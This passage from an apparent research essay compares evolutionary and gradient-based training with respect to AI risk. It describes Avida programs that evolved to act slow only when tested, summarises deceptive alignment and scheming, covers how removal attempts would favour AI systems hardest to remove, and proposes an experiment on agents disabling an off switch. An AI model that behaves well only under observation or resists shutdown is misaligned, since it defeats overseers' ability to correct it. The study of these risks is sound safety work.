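The agents also learned to cooperate without selection between lineages, when Krueger and colleagues replaced PBT's copying with a second layer of REINFORCE that maximised the total reward over several moves. Some agents that used Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action, learned to cooperate without a second layer. In three of five runs, they cooperated 80% to 90% of the time. An agent that cooperates with probability p earns an average of (p − 1)/2 per move, so any method that scores a whole run, including ES, a GA, and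 REINFORCE without discounting, should favour cooperation.

Krueger and colleagues could mostly suppress the effect by moving the agents between copies of the game after every move. If an agent cooperated, the benefit then went to the next agent in that game, which was competing with it to be copied. OpenAI's ES and Uber's GA have a similar safeguard on Atari, where every network starts a new game and so can't leave anything behind for its descendants. Moving agents between environments may not work in richer settings. In a simulated news recommender, PBT selected for accurate predictions of what users would click. The selected recommenders changed their users' interests faster and further than ordinary ones did, and moving them between environments didn't prevent this.

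### Programs that copy themselves

Selection among self-copying programs comes closest to natural selection because a program's fitness is the rate at which it reproduces. In Avida, which Wilke and colleagues used for their experiments on mutation, programs can gain extra processing speed by performing simple tasks, and faster programs make more copies of themselves.

Charles Ofria, one of Avida's developers, wanted to study how organisms evolve to tolerate mutations while keeping them from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, he paused the system and measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment. If the mutant copied itself faster than its parent, he deleted it. Copying rates stayed level at first but then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they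 received those inputs, so they escaped deletion.

Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the main environment, but some organisms still evaded it by performing the tasks only part of the time. Such a mutant had perhaps a 50% chance of appearing slow enough to pass. Because a lineage faced the test only when a new mutation occurred, a mutant that then left 50% more offspring per generation than its rivals would make up for the initial risk within two generations. Ofria finally stopped the cheating by tracking copying rates along each lineage in the main environment and deleting any organism that copied itself faster than its ancestors.

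These organisms had no goals and couldn't plan, so deception can evolve without either. They did reproduce by themselves, but the evasion may not depend on that. If a GA rewarded a certain behaviour during ordinary scoring, and the trainer deleted any network that showed it in a separate test, networks that showed it only during scoring would have the most offspring. Gradient descent creates the same incentive if the reward and the penalty apply in situations that the network can tell apart.

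Tierra, another system of self-copying programs, has produced parasites, parasites of parasites, and arms races between them. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, contrasts it with genetic algorithms, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction. He is replying to the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels, who draw a similar distinction between "breeder" and "ecosystem" evolution and put genetic algorithms in the first category. They think some new methods are moving towards the second, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which a language model rewrites the code of software agents and the best versions become parents. Boudry answers that its agents reproduce according to their scores on programming tests that people chose.

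Müller and colleagues disagree more sharply with Boudry about how much safety comes from breeding. They point out that farmers select for traits such as milk yield, which don't affect whether a cow can be controlled, while developers select AI systems for intelligence, which might affect whether the systems can be controlled. Boudry replies that chess programs have become far better than any human player without becoming harder to control. This is weak evidence about general-purpose agents, since a chess program can only choose moves and can't affect whether anyone switches it off.

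Both sides agree that AI systems reproducing outside human control would be dangerous, because every incomplete attempt to remove them would favour the ones hardest to remove. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) considers a gradual route to that point, in which AI systems design their successors. At least at first, people would decide which lineages received computing power.

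### The analogy between evolution and training

Writers on AI motives often compare training with evolution, but they usually mean training by gradient descent. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls gradient descent the most salient selection pressure on today's most powerful systems. Selection in this broad sense means any process that favours some behaviours over others, so switching from gradient descent to ES wouldn't introduce it.

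*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses evolution to explain how a trained system could acquire goals of its own. Evolution selected humans for spreading their genes, but people pursue other things, such as food and company, and sometimes choose not to have children. Training might likewise produce a network that searches for ways to achieve some goal other than its reward. The paper calls the comparison only "an evocative analogy" and bases its case on separate arguments.

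One of these arguments concerns a hypothetical agent that protects its own goal. Training rewards the agent for reaching corner A of a grid, but its own goal is to reach corner B. It will face five episodes, and the trainer can change its weights after each of the first two, but not later. If it goes to B in the first episode, the trainer corrects it and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A twice and then to B, it reaches B three times. An agent that understood this would behave well in training to keep its goal.

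Hubinger and colleagues say this "deceptive alignment" requires a goal that extends beyond the next change to the weights, knowledge of what training rewards, and an expectation that the threat of modification will end. None of these conditions requires a population or competition to reproduce. The methods would differ in how a good score protected the goal. Under gradient descent or ES, a good score would give the next update less reason to change the weights that produce the goal. In a GA, a good score could make the network the elite, whose weights are all copied exactly into the next generation.

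They mention genetic algorithms only to group them with gradient descent as forms of local search. A local search can find a complicated network only if performance mostly improves along some path to it, and they think the ability to escape dead ends is likely to be critical. A GA's ability to keep rare successes could therefore matter to their argument. However, they also suggest that evolution favours compact, general-purpose problem-solvers partly because DNA specifies a brain only indirectly. ES and Uber's GA change the weights directly, as gradient descent does, so this pressure would be absent.

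Carlsmith estimates a chance of about 25% that a model would scheme in this way, performing well in training largely to gain power for itself or other AIs later. His estimate is for a goal-directed model somewhat above human level, trained by text prediction and then by reinforcement learning from human feedback on long, realistic tasks. It does not cover models trained with ES or GAs, but it implies that he considers a serious risk possible without either.

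Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects a different use of the analogy, in which some writers expect AI abilities to jump suddenly, as human abilities did once brains evolved that could learn faster than genes could change. Pope points out that animals do most of their learning within a lifetime and lose most of it when they die, while selection only slightly shifts the traits of the next generation. ES and Uber's GA don't share this structure either, because they keep a network's weights fixed while it plays and pass on changes to the weights themselves. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that a difference in mechanism alone doesn't rule out evolution as evidence altogether. The dispute is about sudden gains in ability, so it doesn't settle whether evolutionary training would favour self-protection.

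### An experiment that could compare the methods

No published experiment appears to compare self-preserving behaviour in networks trained by gradient descent, ES and a GA. A small one would take fairly little compute. Researchers could train the same network to collect points in a simple grid world where an operator sometimes switches the agent off and the agent can disable the switch. They would train it separately with REINFORCE, ES, a GA and PBT, using the same undiscounted total reward for each.

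The main comparison would use three versions of the task, in which disabling the switch raises the score, leaves it unchanged, or lowers it slightly. If only the score matters, every method should produce agents that disable the switch in the first version and avoid doing so in the third. In the second, agents should disable it only by chance, though perhaps more often with the GA, where neutral changes spread along with useful ones. A fourth version could make the switch hard to disable and give no reward for partial progress, to test whether the GA keeps rare discoveries that ES loses.

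The researchers would also need a condition that imitates natural selection, in which disabling the switch lowers an agent's score but guarantees it a place among the GA's parents. Selection should then favour self-protection despite the lower score, which would confirm that the experiment can detect the effect. They would have to compare agents with similar scores, since a more capable agent might disable the switch only because it had learned how. They would need about 60 runs of each method to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between one that produces the behaviour in 10% of runs and one that produces it in 30%.
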